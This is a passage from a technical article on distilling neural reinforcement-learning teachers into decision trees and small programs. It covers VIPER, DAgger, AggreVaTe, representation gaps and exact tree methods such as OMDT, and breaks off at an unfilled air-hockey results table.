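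Deep Q-networks, a common type of game-playing network, learn a Q-function during training, but teachers trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO do not. For those teachers, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action, which a variant of reinforcement learning theory justifies. This uses the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters, although a network can give one action a very high probability even when the choice matters little.

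VIPER's weights also fail to select the right program in the corridor example. Each weight depends on the worst available action, and trying to go down in the wrong place loses the whole prize, so every position from −9 to 9 has the same weight of 33. `always left` therefore still scores better on a weighted count of disagreements, as it does on a plain count. The exact loss $V-Q$ selects the right program only because it assigns different losses to different wrong actions.

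### What VIPER gives up

Q-DAgger's guarantee is hard to apply to trees for the same reason as DAgger's, which is that trees have no convex loss. Refitting on all the pooled data, called follow-the-leader, provably works well in some convex problems, but that guarantee doesn't carry over to trees. CART adds a further approximation because it chooses one split at a time, so it may miss the best tree of a given size even on a fixed set of examples.

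So the bound does not apply to the trees VIPER returns. Nothing guarantees that later trees improve on earlier ones, or that any of them comes close to the best tree the language allows. The identity between summed losses and the difference in return still holds, because it applies to any policy, however it was found. The final test also protects against returning a bad late tree.

### How small the trees are, and how well they perform

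On Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a version of DAgger whose loss simply counts disagreements with the teacher. Both methods trained decision trees on a few numbers describing the ball and the paddle, while the teacher played from the screen image. Scores run from −21 to 21. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Pong score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
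|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

DAgger also reached a perfect score, so trees could express a policy that wins every point. Weighting mainly made the trees smaller, probably because a tree trained only to match the teacher as often as possible uses many of its nodes to reproduce the teacher's movements while the ball is far away. The difference is largest at a score of 20, where VIPER's tree is 27 times smaller than DAgger's. Gaining the last point takes a VIPER tree with six times as many nodes.

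On cart-pole, VIPER's three-node tree earned the full reward of 200. Fitted Q-iteration, an older way to train a tree by reinforcement learning without a teacher, had reached only 104 after 200,000 episodes. On half-cheetah, the 9,757-node tree earned 4,014, about 96% of the network's 4,189.

Smaller trees may not match a stronger teacher's reward. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* limited trees to a size of 1,024. Its tree earned 5,023 on half-cheetah, compared with the teacher's 8,898, and 1,815 on a walking robot, compared with 3,917. On a swimming robot, both earned 355. Both the teacher and the size limit differ from those used by Bastani and colleagues, so comparing the two half-cheetah results does not isolate the effect of the size limit.

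Weighting looks less important in broader comparisons. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled networks into roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. Q-DAgger did best on four Atari games in which the policies received the positions of objects instead of pixels, but even there the students fell short of their teachers on average. Kohler and colleagues used Q-DAgger only with deep Q-networks, so they did not test it on their robot tasks, which had continuous actions and a different kind of teacher.

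In Garrido-Merchán's experiments, ordinary CART trees and VIPER trees performed about equally well. Both learned from states the student visited, but they differed in how they weighted those states. Averaged over several settings, the rule lists scored 78.5 points below CART and 76.2 below VIPER on cart-pole. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, they scored 15.0 and 14.0 points below. The teachers were PPO networks, which learn no Q-function, so this is a weaker test of weighting than Pong was. Still, the order-of-magnitude saving on Pong comes from a single game, so it is weak evidence that weighting helps in general.

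### AggreVaTe: a price for every action

Four years before VIPER, Ross and Bagnell proposed AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which uses the cost of each action directly. The student performs the task until a randomly chosen moment, tries one action, and then the teacher takes over until the end. The method records the total cost from that moment on. After many episodes, it fits a new student to choose the actions with the lowest recorded costs. The process then repeats, pooling the data from all rounds.

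This works on the corridor. Going left at position −9 loses the prize of 33, while going right there loses nothing, because the teacher can walk back. `Always right` therefore has the lower total from the first round onwards.

The drawback of AggreVaTe is that it needs more data than DAgger. A 1,000-step episode gives DAgger 1,000 labels, one per step, but gives AggreVaTe only the long-term loss from one action in one state. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with plain imitation and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. VIPER avoids the extra episodes by calculating losses from a Q-function the teacher has already learned, so it depends on that function being accurate in states the teacher rarely visited.

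Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues later adapted the method to neural students in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, training them by gradient descent. Some of these students outperformed their teachers on simulated robot tasks, which is possible because the costs show when another action would have been better than the teacher's. The guarantee they cite for the original method assumes that the set of policies is convex and contains the teacher. A small program language usually meets neither condition.

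### Several trees at once

Criticality is harder to define when several agents act together, because the harm done by one agent's mistake depends on the others. The simplest extension, which *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls IVIPER, trains a tree for each agent as if its teammates were still neural networks. Its weakness is that each tree learns to rely on those networks but must then act alongside other trees, which are worse teammates.

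MAVIPER collects data with all the trees acting together. It calculates each state's weight by averaging over what the other agents might do, then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. While growing one tree, it predicts how the others will act once fully grown and drops examples in which too few of them would choose correctly, because one agent's correct action helps little if its partners get theirs wrong.

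MAVIPER's clearest gain over IVIPER came in a game in which two defenders must cover two targets to mislead an attacker. With trees four levels deep, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes against a range of opponents, and MAVIPER's in about 77%. MAVIPER's two trees mostly focused on different targets, while IVIPER's both focused on the same one. Removing either the new weighting or the predictions reduced MAVIPER's performance. The two methods did about equally well on some other tasks.

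Joint training is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the trees by computing one set of weights from the whole team's average Q-function, then fits each tree separately. It matched the performance of earlier methods in a fraction of the time.

### When the teacher's own values mislead

Weighting some mistakes more heavily makes the search favor programs that avoid them, but this doesn't help if the language can't express such a program. The weighting may even focus the search on a part of the task that no available program can handle.

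Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with two roads to the same destination. The short one is narrow, with a cliff on either side, and the long one is safe. The teacher takes the short road and stays on it. No program in the student's language can stay on that road, so a program that copies the teacher's choice will fall, even though some programs could follow the long road safely.

Suppose the teacher loses 10 points on the short, narrow road by the cliff and 15 on the long road, and a fall loses 100. At the junction, the teacher's values give a penalty of 5 for turning towards the long road and 0 for turning towards the narrow one, because they are calculated as if the teacher will drive from there. The pooled data also contain states on the narrow road, where every program does badly, but these states add the same penalty to a program's total whichever way it turns at the junction. The search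 therefore favours programs that turn towards the cliff, even though it has the teacher's penalty for every action.

This does not contradict the identity between summed losses and return. On its own journeys, a program that takes the long road has a total loss of 5, and one that takes the narrow road has a total loss of about 90. But the search compares candidates on states that earlier students visited, so the safe program's loss also includes states on the narrow road, which it would never take.

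Ross and Bagnell also describe a method that reverses the roles. It starts from states like those the teacher reaches, tries an action, and lets the current student finish the episode. The value recorded for the narrow road then reflects the student's fall. This corrects the values but requires many more episodes. The method may suit cases where no student can equal the teacher, although it still cannot produce a driver that stays on the narrow road.

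Garrido-Merchán's cart-pole programs scored much higher when written in a slightly richer language. The nine-rule lists that scored about 210 could only test whether each sensor reading was above or below one threshold. With two thresholds per reading, the lists grew to about 34 rules and scored 473, close to the networks' 490.

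## Why might a program be unable to express the teacher's policy?

The cart-pole lists did much better when written in a slightly richer language, so the original language must have caused much of their shortfall.

To define the representation gap exactly, let $\Pi$ be the set of programs the language allows, and let the teacher control an episode. For each program $\pi$, let $d(\pi)$ be the probability that at some point in the episode $\pi$ would have chosen a different action. There is a representation gap if this probability is above zero for every program:

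$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} d(\pi) > 0 .$$

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation when the environment changes, uses almost the same quantity under the name best-in-class misspecification. It calculates $d(\pi)$ in two environments and takes the larger value. If $d(\pi)$ is zero, a deterministic program makes the same choices as a deterministic teacher, so it stays on the teacher's path and earns the same return. This is a strict standard, because a program that differs from its teacher at a random 1% of steps will do so at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes.

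The distillation gap is a loss of return, which can have causes other than the language's inability to express the teacher's policy. For example, removing input augmentation from NDPS ruined the TORCS programs even though the teacher and the language stayed the same. A language that can't express the teacher's policy may still contain a different one that earns as much return.

Rajabpour and colleagues define the representation gap as the inability to represent the teacher's policy, and credit the term to Qiu and Zhu's *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (2022). Qiu and Zhu write instead of a "performance gap" and a "distillation gap", both of which refer to reward. They describe the same underlying idea, though, attributing the shortfall to the very different policy spaces of networks and programs. They also warn in the appendix that the best imitator could be much worse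 than the best program in the language. Verma and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that their network might not be expressible in the policy language. Theorists of imitation learning usually call the same problem misspecification.

### Programs that are too small

Any limit on a program's length rules out some policies. A decision tree with 16 leaves can divide the states into at most 16 regions, each with one action, so it cannot copy a teacher whose policy needs more than 16 regions.

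*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example from a 12-by-12 version of Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. VIPER trained a small tree to imitate a complex policy, but the tree could not represent all of the teacher's actions. Some of its leaves covered the right-hand part of the grid, where the teacher often went but the much simpler student did not, as a plot of 10,000 runs showed. Those leaves did not improve the student's return, and they left fewer for the rest of the grid. A tree optimised directly for return used its leaves on states it reached.

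The program size needed depends on the task and the constructs available in the language. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a large class of gridworlds, there is an optimal program whose size is polynomial in the number of regions in the grid. These programs rely on loops. The paper leaves open how much worse an even smaller program would have to perform.

### Boundaries at the wrong angle

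An ordinary decision tree tests one reading at a time, so it can only cut the state space parallel to its axes, as Milani and colleagues point out. The language that Inala and colleagues used for parking has the same restriction, because its conditions compare single readings with constants and join these comparisons with "and" or "or".

Suppose a teacher has two readings, $x$ and $y$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. It goes left when $y > x$ and right otherwise. A tree with the single test $y > 0.5$ chooses the wrong action in a quarter of the states. To do better, it can divide the range of $x$ into $k$ equal columns and place a threshold on $y$ halfway up the diagonal in each one. Within a column, the tree is then wrong in two small triangles whose short sides are $1/(2k)$. The total error is

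$$k \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{2k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4k}.$$

Suppose the teacher chooses between two actions by checking whether $y > x$, and the student is a decision tree whose tests each compare one variable with a constant. The tree can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, and it takes 25 columns and 50 leaves to reduce its disagreement with the teacher to 1% of the unit square. A language that allows weighted sums, such as the TORCS sketch, needs only the test $y - x > 0$.

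No finite tree matches this teacher exactly, but a larger tree always comes closer, so the angle of the boundary matters most when the tree's size is also limited. The remaining mistakes may do little harm because they lie next to the boundary, where a teacher's two actions are often about equally good.

### Inputs the program cannot read

A larger program does not help if it lacks the information the teacher acts on. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) calls the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

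Weihs and colleagues give an example with four doors. The first opens with a fixed ten-symbol code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes at random from episode to episode. The teacher's input includes which door is good, so it always opens that one. The student's input doesn't include this, and across episodes the teacher opens each of the three doors equally often. If the student copies those frequencies, its average return is $(2 - 2 - 2)/3$, or about −0.67. Its best policy would be to enter the code for a reward of 1, but the teacher never demonstrates this. In their experiments, the best pure imitation method scored −0.59.

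They also prove what imitation produces in such cases. Let $f(S)$ be the part of the state $S$ that the student observes. Many states may look the same to the student, and it has to use one set of action probabilities, $q$, for all of them. Let $\bar p(a)$ be the average probability that the teacher gives to action $a$ across the states that look like $o$. Averaged over those states, the usual training loss is

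$$-\sum_a \bar p(a)\,\log q(a),$$

which is smallest when $q = \bar p$. The student therefore learns the teacher's average behaviour,

$$\pi_{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbf{E}\bigl[\pi_{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\bigr].$$

The result assumes that the student can represent any policy that depends only on what it observes. A deterministic program can't choose actions at random. Fitting it to match the teacher as often as possible makes it take the teacher's most common action, and fitting it by least squares to numerical actions makes it output their mean.

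Averaging can waste many steps even when no single step is disastrous. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a line of 21 cells and has to reach a goal at one end or the other. The teacher knows where the goal is and needs 10 steps. The student can see only one cell in each direction. A sensible student would walk to one end, look, and turn back if necessary, which takes 19 steps on average. But the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so a student that imitates it moves at random until it sees an end, and needs 91 steps on average.

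Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with neural students, training 25 for each combination of teacher and student viewing distance. When both could see equally far, the students performed close to the best possible. Students were much slower when the teacher could see even slightly further, although the largest differences did not consistently give the worst results. Because the students were networks, the experiment measures the effect of missing information separately from the effect of a restricted language.

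A student with fewer inputs than its teacher may also need an action that the teacher never demonstrates. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent has to cross rivers of lava. With the lights on, the best imitation method scored 0.88 out of 1. They then turned the lights off and gave the agent a light switch. The teacher never used the switch because it knew the whole map, and its imitators scored 0. ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues proposed, scored 0.80. It trains an extra copy of the student by imitation alone, follows the teacher mainly in states where this copy can reproduce the teacher's actions, and learns from reward elsewhere.

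The TORCS steering program has a similar limitation because it reads only the car's position across the track. If its recent readings are the same just before a bend and on a straight, it has to steer the same way in both places, while the network can steer differently. The sketch let the search use any of the 29 sensors, so the language did not cause this limitation. If the grammar had offered only track position and engine speed, the same omission would have been a representation gap.

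### No memory of what came before

Rajabpour and colleagues give an example from Karel, a gridworld in which a robot has to climb a staircase. If the robot can perceive only the cells next to it, it may see the same thing on the way up and on the way down. A rule based only on the current view has to choose the same action both times. They solved this for a simple network by adding the robot's last action to its observation.

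Programs differ in how much memory they have. A Karel program runs once for a whole episode. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) explains that the program's current position in its code serves as its internal state, which determines the next action together with the current observation. An NDPS program instead starts afresh at every time step. Its integral term adds up the last five readings, so the program cannot respond to an older event unless that event still affects the current readings.

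Lacking loops limits a program less than lacking memory, because the environment already calls the policy repeatedly. Rajabpour and colleagues note that a decision tree could encode the back-and-forth movements of the parking task if it received its last action as an input. Qiu and Zhu trained programs without loops on reward alone and tested them on two tasks from Inala and colleagues. In harder test conditions, the programs safely completed all 500 parking runs and 85.6% of 500 quadcopter flights past obstacles. Networks trained with the same algorithm safely completed 82.6% of the parking runs and 69.6% of the flights.

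A program's lack of memory causes a representation gap only if the teacher uses memory. A network that reads only the current sensor values doesn't, so lacking memory puts a program with the same inputs at no disadvantage.

### Too few kinds of controller

A language for continuous actions has to specify which formulas can produce a number. If it offers only PID controllers, every action comes from pushing some reading towards a fixed target. Qiu and Zhu could not train any single PID controller to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, though this doesn't prove that no such controller exists. Adding an `if` and a constant was enough. The resulting program applies a constant torque of 2.39 while the pendulum hangs low, then switches to a PID controller once the pendulum is near the top.

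In TORCS, the program's steering varied much less than its teacher's. On the Aalborg track, the network's steering commands had a standard deviation of 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it spent most of the race close to full lock in one direction or the other. The program's standard deviation was 0.25. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to the limits of the programming language, since a PID controller with very large gains would also jump between the two extremes once the simulator clipped its output.

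Restrictions like these are deliberate. Allowing more kinds of formula could remove the representation gap, but the search might then fail to find a good program, as it did when Verma and colleagues removed the sketch.

### The floor under DAgger's error

Each of these causes puts a lower limit on the $\epsilon$ in DAgger's bound. Ross and colleagues define it after $N$ rounds as

$$\epsilon_N = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{E}_{s \sim d_i}\bigl[\ell(s,\pi)\bigr],$$

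where $d_i$ is the distribution of states visited in round $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss for disagreeing with the teacher. The expectations are exact, as if each round contained infinitely many episodes, so $\epsilon_N$ contains no sampling error for further data to remove. More rounds can change it, because new students visit different states, but it stays above zero as long as every program in the language makes mistakes on the pooled states.

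Ross and Bagnell separate the two sources of error in their analysis of AggreVaTe. The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ measures how much worse the successive students did, on average, than the best single program in hindsight. The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ measures how far that best program falls short of choosing the cheapest action in every state, given that the teacher takes over afterwards. With a suitable learning algorithm, $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ goes to zero as the rounds continue, which leaves

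$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T\epsilon_{\text{class}} .$$

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that cannot avoid mistakes must interact with the environment to learn which ones are serious. It also proves that the search benefits from including states that good policies available to the learner would visit, as well as those the expert visits. The driver who cannot stay on the narrow cliff road would therefore practise on the long, safe one.

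A language's minimum imitation error also sets a minimum for the performance bound, but the program's return may not be lower than the teacher's. A language with a large minimum error can still contain a program that performs the task perfectly, though imitation may miss that program because it selects for agreement with the teacher.

### A car and an obstacle

In a constructed example, a car approaches an obstacle from one of four sideways positions, $x = -0.2, -0.1, 0.1$ or $0.2$. It makes one steering move $a$, and passes the obstacle if $|x + a| \ge 0.5$. Passing earns 1 and crashing earns 0. The teacher always passes by going round the nearer side, with $a = -1$ from the two positions on the left and $a = 1$ from the two on the right.

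A program in the student's language can only output the same constant $a$ at every position. The teacher outputs both −1 and 1, which no single constant can match, so there is a representation gap. The table compares three programs over the four positions.

| Program | Squared error | Absolute error | Crashes | Sum of $V-Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = -1$ | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = 0$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
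| $a = 1$ | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Least squares chooses the program $a = 0$, the mean of the teacher's actions, which drives into the obstacle every time. The program $a = 1$ has twice the squared error and never crashes. The sum of plain distances, which NDPS minimises when there is one action, doesn't distinguish between them because it is 4 for every constant from −1 to 1. Counting exact disagreements would happen to work here, since $a = 1$ disagrees with the teacher twice and $a = 0$ four times, but exact matches are too rare for this count to be useful for most steering programs.

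The average squared error of the best constant stays at 1 however many episodes DAgger collects. Each episode has only one move, so the student's choice doesn't affect which positions appear, and every round adds more examples of the same four.

Weighting the states by criticality makes no difference either, for the same reason as in the corridor with two prizes. In each of the four positions, the teacher's value is 1 and the worst action earns 0, so every weight is 1 and the least-squares solution is still $a = 0$.

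Scoring the student's own action with the teacher's Q-function does separate the programs. In all four positions, $Q(x, 1) = 1$ and $Q(x, 0) = 0$, so $a = 1$ has no loss and $a = 0$ has a loss of 4. The loss is also zero for any other constant action with $|a| \ge 0.7$, including $a = -1$, because all of these miss the obstacle from every position.

A teacher that always passed on the right would also earn full reward, and the program $a = 1$ would copy it exactly. The representation gap therefore depends on the teacher as well as on the language. Because both teachers earn the same reward, ordinary reinforcement learning does not favor the one that a program can copy.

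## How much of a program's shortfall comes from its language?

When a program earns less than its teacher, its language may have nothing better to offer. But the language may also contain a good program that imitation passes over, or a close imitator that the search never finds. To separate these cases, let $R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$, and compare four policies. They are the teacher, the program $\pi_{\text{best}}$ with the highest return in the language, the program $\pi_{\text{im}}$ that imitates the teacher most closely, and the program $\hat\pi$ that the method actually produces. The distillation gap is then a sum of three losses:

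$$R(\text{teacher}) - R(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{R(\text{teacher}) - R(\pi_{\text{best}})}_{\text{language}} + \underbrace{R(\pi_{\text{best}}) - R(\pi_{\text{im}})}_{\text{imitation}} + \underbrace{R(\pi_{\text{im}}) - R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{search}}$$

The loss from the language is negative if some program in the language outperforms the teacher, which is easy when the teacher is poor. The loss from imitation is never negative, because no program in the language earns more reward than $\pi_{\text{best}}$. The loss from search includes sampling error, such as error from having too few labelled states. It can be negative if the search misses the closest imitator and happens to return a program that copies the teacher less closely but earns more reward.

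In the obstacle example, the teacher and the program $a = 1$ both earn 1, so none of the shortfall comes from the language. Imitation by least squares gives $a = 0$, which earns 0, so the whole shortfall comes from imitation.

Separating the language's share of the loss from imitation's share makes some earlier evidence look weaker. The cart-pole rule lists scored much higher with a second threshold per reading, but a richer language can reduce both shares, so the gain may be larger than the loss caused by allowing only one threshold. Imitation may have failed to select a better list with one threshold per reading.

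### What one good program can show

The best program in a language is usually unknown, but any good program $b$ in the language puts a bound on how much of the shortfall comes from the language. If $b$ earns $R(b)$, the language accounts for at most $R(\text{teacher}) - R(b)$. Imitation and search together then account for at least $R(b) - R(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the distilled program.

The reasoning works in only one direction, because failing to find a good program does not prove that none exists. In TORCS, for example, the search without a teacher never found a program that could complete a lap of Aalborg, so it gives no bound on how much of the distilled driver's 49-second shortfall comes from the language.

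Qiu and Zhu provide better reference programs, because they trained programs on reward alone and compared them with programs that imitated a neural teacher. In two of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant walks to a goal. In the others, a half-cheetah jumps three hurdles and a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. Each score is the final distance from the goal divided by the starting distance, averaged over ten training runs, so 0 is perfect and 1 means no progress. The last two columns apply the bounds above.

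| Task | Teacher | Imitating program | Reward-trained program | Language, at most | Imitation and search, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, cross-shaped maze | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Ant, random goal | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.17 |

Going by these figures, almost none of the shortfall comes from the language, and on the hurdles the language can express a program that does far better than the teacher. The imitating programs' results varied considerably, with standard deviations from 0.16 to 0.24, but differences this large over ten runs are unlikely to be due to chance.

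### Did both kinds of program share a language?

The bounds hold only if the imitating and reward-trained programs come from the same language. In their appendix, Qiu and Zhu state that they do for a second comparison, on eight standard control tasks. For the four tasks above, they say only that both kinds of program used the same smooth version of `if`, and they give no depth limit for the imitating programs. The natural reading is still that both kinds share a language. Depth probably matters little, since reward-trained programs did about equally well with depth limits of 5, 6 and 7.

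Two features of this language affect what the result means. The smooth `if` mixes the actions of its branches instead of choosing one, with weights that depend on how strongly the condition holds. The language also includes ready-made skills, such as moving the ant up or left, and each skill is a trained neural network. One branch of the cross-maze program, for example, is 95% "up" and 5% "left".

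When Qiu and Zhu replaced these skills with linear formulas and trained on reward again, the distances rose to 0.87, 0.95, 0.57 and 0.36. The smaller language may well be an obstacle, but a failed search could also explain these poor scores. So the first result shows that a language with neural skills built in is not the obstacle, but it provides little evidence about a language made only of readable formulas.

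Results are mixed on the eight standard tasks, which use linear formulas. On half-cheetah running, the teacher scored 14,627, the imitating program 3,569 and the reward-trained program 10,773. The language therefore accounts for at most 3,854 of the 11,058 points lost, about 35%. On hopper, a one-legged robot, the language accounts for at most 99 of the 1,988 points lost, and imitation and search account for the rest. On a two-legged walking task, the imitating program scored 273 and the reward-trained one 274, against the teacher's 287, so the language could account for almost all of that small gap. Each score is an average of only three runs.

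Qiu and Zhu also describe one way imitation did harm. In the cross-shaped maze, the teacher reached one of the three goals more reliably than the others. The imitating program exaggerated this bias and sometimes walked towards the favoured goal when the target was elsewhere.

### Separating imitation from search

These comparisons still combine the losses from imitation and search, because the two kinds of program came from different search methods. An NDPS-style search produced the imitating programs, while gradient training of a weighted blend of programs produced the reward-trained ones.

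A simple check would be to measure how closely the reward-trained program agrees with the teacher, using the same states and the same measure as the imitation method. If it agrees more closely than the imitating program, the search missed a better imitator. If it agrees less closely but gets more reward, the imitation measure ranks the two programs in the opposite order from reward. A fuller experiment would run the same gradient method twice, once to maximise reward and once to match the teacher's actions.

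The reference program also has to be a finished program. A weighted blend of many programs can do things that none of them can do alone, so its return puts no bound on the loss from the language. Hu and colleagues show how much the final selection can cost. Let $m$ be the share of the blend's weight on the parts that selection deletes. Let $Q_{\text{del}}$ and $Q_{\text{keep}}$ be the average values, under the blend, of following the deleted and the retained parts. The change in return is then

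$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\bigl[\,m\,(Q_{\text{keep}} - Q_{\text{del}})\bigr],$$

averaged over the states that the selected program visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, deleting 30% of the weight when the deleted parts are worth 1 more costs 30 points of return.

In their own run of Qiu and Zhu's method on the random-goal task, performance dropped suddenly when they selected a single program halfway through training, and it did not recover in the remaining half. Qiu and Zhu had reported that retraining restored the performance of their selected programs. The scores in the table above are for programs after selection and retraining, so they are valid reference points.

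### Computing the best tree

For small tasks, $\pi_{\text{best}}$ itself can be calculated. Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer do this for decision trees of limited depth in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every outcome of every action.

OMDT works with the variables $x_{s,a}$, the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward, the return is $\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r(s,a)$. The agent has to reach a state before it can act there, so the variables must satisfy

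$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

for every state $s$. Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a$. Maximising the return under these equations alone gives the best unrestricted policy.

OMDT then describes a tree by adding yes-or-no variables for the reading and threshold each node tests, the leaf each state reaches, and the action each leaf takes. Constraints set $x_{s,a}$ to zero whenever the tree would not take action $a$ in state $s$. A standard solver looks for better trees while lowering an upper limit on what any tree of that size could earn. Vos and Verwer count the best tree found as optimal once it earns within 0.01% of that limit.

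They compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, using trees of depth three, which have at most eight leaves. VIPER had an ideal teacher, the exact optimal policy with exact values for every action. This rules out a poor teacher or inaccurate values as explanations. Returns run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the optimal policy, and each method had up to two hours. These six tasks show the range of results:

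| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | Proved optimal | Language | Imitation and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no | at most 0.32 | at least 0.49 |
| Exclusive-or | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes | 0 | 0.66 |
| Tiger chasing antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no | at most 0.48 | at least 0.62 |
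| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no | at most 0.20 | at least 0 |

On the two smaller lakes, restricting the tree to eight leaves lowers the score by only 0.04 or 0.05, and most of VIPER's shortfall comes from imitation and search. On three other tasks, including simplified blackjack, VIPER and OMDT both reached 1.00. On tic-tac-toe, OMDT ran out of time before finding a tree as good as VIPER's, so VIPER's tree gives the best bound on what a tree of this size can score.

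The exclusive-or task separates all three losses. The correct action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, and the agent gains 1 for each correct action and loses 1 for each mistake. A tree with a full score must choose the teacher's action almost everywhere, which also makes it a near-perfect imitator, so the entire 0.66 loss comes from search. CART picks one split at a time, and the first split appears useless here because both actions remain about equally common on either side of it.

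### How large a task can exact methods handle?

OMDT proved its tree optimal on 7 of the 13 tasks. It took two seconds on the lake with 16 states and about 42 minutes on a stock-ordering task with 101 states and 100 actions.

Later methods find good trees for larger tasks, usually without such a proof. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) alternate between calculating the value of each state under the current tree and finding the best new tree with those values held fixed. They tested tasks with up to 7,958 states, allowing an hour for each. Starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, their method scored 0.64 on a model of a network protocol, where OMDT alone reached 0.05 in an hour. On the tiger task, the same approach scored 0.65 and OMDT 0.81. The method is guaranteed to reach the best tree only if some tree of the permitted size is an optimal policy,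 in which case the language causes none of the shortfall.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a shortfall caused by the language. A robot crosses a maze in which each move has a 10% chance of slipping. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3, so the depth limit adds half a step on average.

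The method dtPaynt takes a set of candidate trees and calculates the best policy possible when the choices in different states need not fit into one tree. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the set. Otherwise, a solver checks whether a tree in the set can express the policy, and if none can, dtPaynt divides the set and repeats. On models with up to 10,000 states, OMDT never found a better tree than dtPaynt at any depth within 20 minutes, except on some of the smallest models. Most runs reached the time limit without proving that their tree was optimal. dtPaynt can also handle some models with about a million states, but only when a small tree is good enough. In two of the five large cases the paper lists, a single leaf with no tests was optimal.

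Andriushchenko and colleagues also found tasks in which one optimal policy fits in a tree of depth two, but the optimal policy computed by a standard tool does not fit in a tree of depth five. A student limited to depth five could not copy the tool's policy exactly, even though its language can express another optimal policy.

### Comparing many kinds of student

Exact methods can't handle the robot and video-game tasks that interest most researchers. Kohler and colleagues instead kept the teacher fixed and varied the student. They fitted 15 classes of student to trained networks from a public collection: linear formulas, and several sizes each of small networks, ordinary decision trees, and trees that can test weighted sums of inputs. Of the roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

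They then rewrote the policies as plain Python with every operation spelled out, and measured running time and file size. Running time stands in for how hard it would be for a person to work out one action, and file size for how hard it would be to read the whole program. Before this rewriting, policies of very different sizes within a class had almost the same measurements.

Students nearly always matched their teachers on the simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and the Atari games. No class of student was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of return and simplicity on a moon-landing task, and a tree did so on Pong. No student solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which the students received 180 numbers as input.

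These differences can't be attributed to the language, because Kohler and colleagues fitted each class with a different method, using regression for linear formulas, CART for trees and gradient descent for networks. A tree may therefore do worse than a network because CART is greedy, as in the exclusive-or task. Their procedure also returns the last student rather than the best one, so the averages include more loss from search. They say they were not benchmarking imitation algorithms.

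### A matched comparison from robot air hockey

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) isolates the effect of the student class much more carefully. All its students are neural networks, so the results are not direct evidence about programs, but researchers could use the same design for program languages.

Fan and Obst trained one teacher to defend a goal in air hockey with a simulated robot arm that loses sight of the puck for up to 400 milliseconds. They froze the teacher and distilled it into seven kinds of student that differ mainly in their memory. Every kind learned from the same 20,000 teacher episodes and from 20,000 more in which students of that kind played and the teacher supplied the actions to imitate, as in one round of DAgger. All seven kinds used the same training settings and the same five random seeds. Fan and Obst opened the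 final set of 225 test shots only after they had frozen all 35 students.

| Policy | Saves with the puck hidden for 400 ms |
|---|---|
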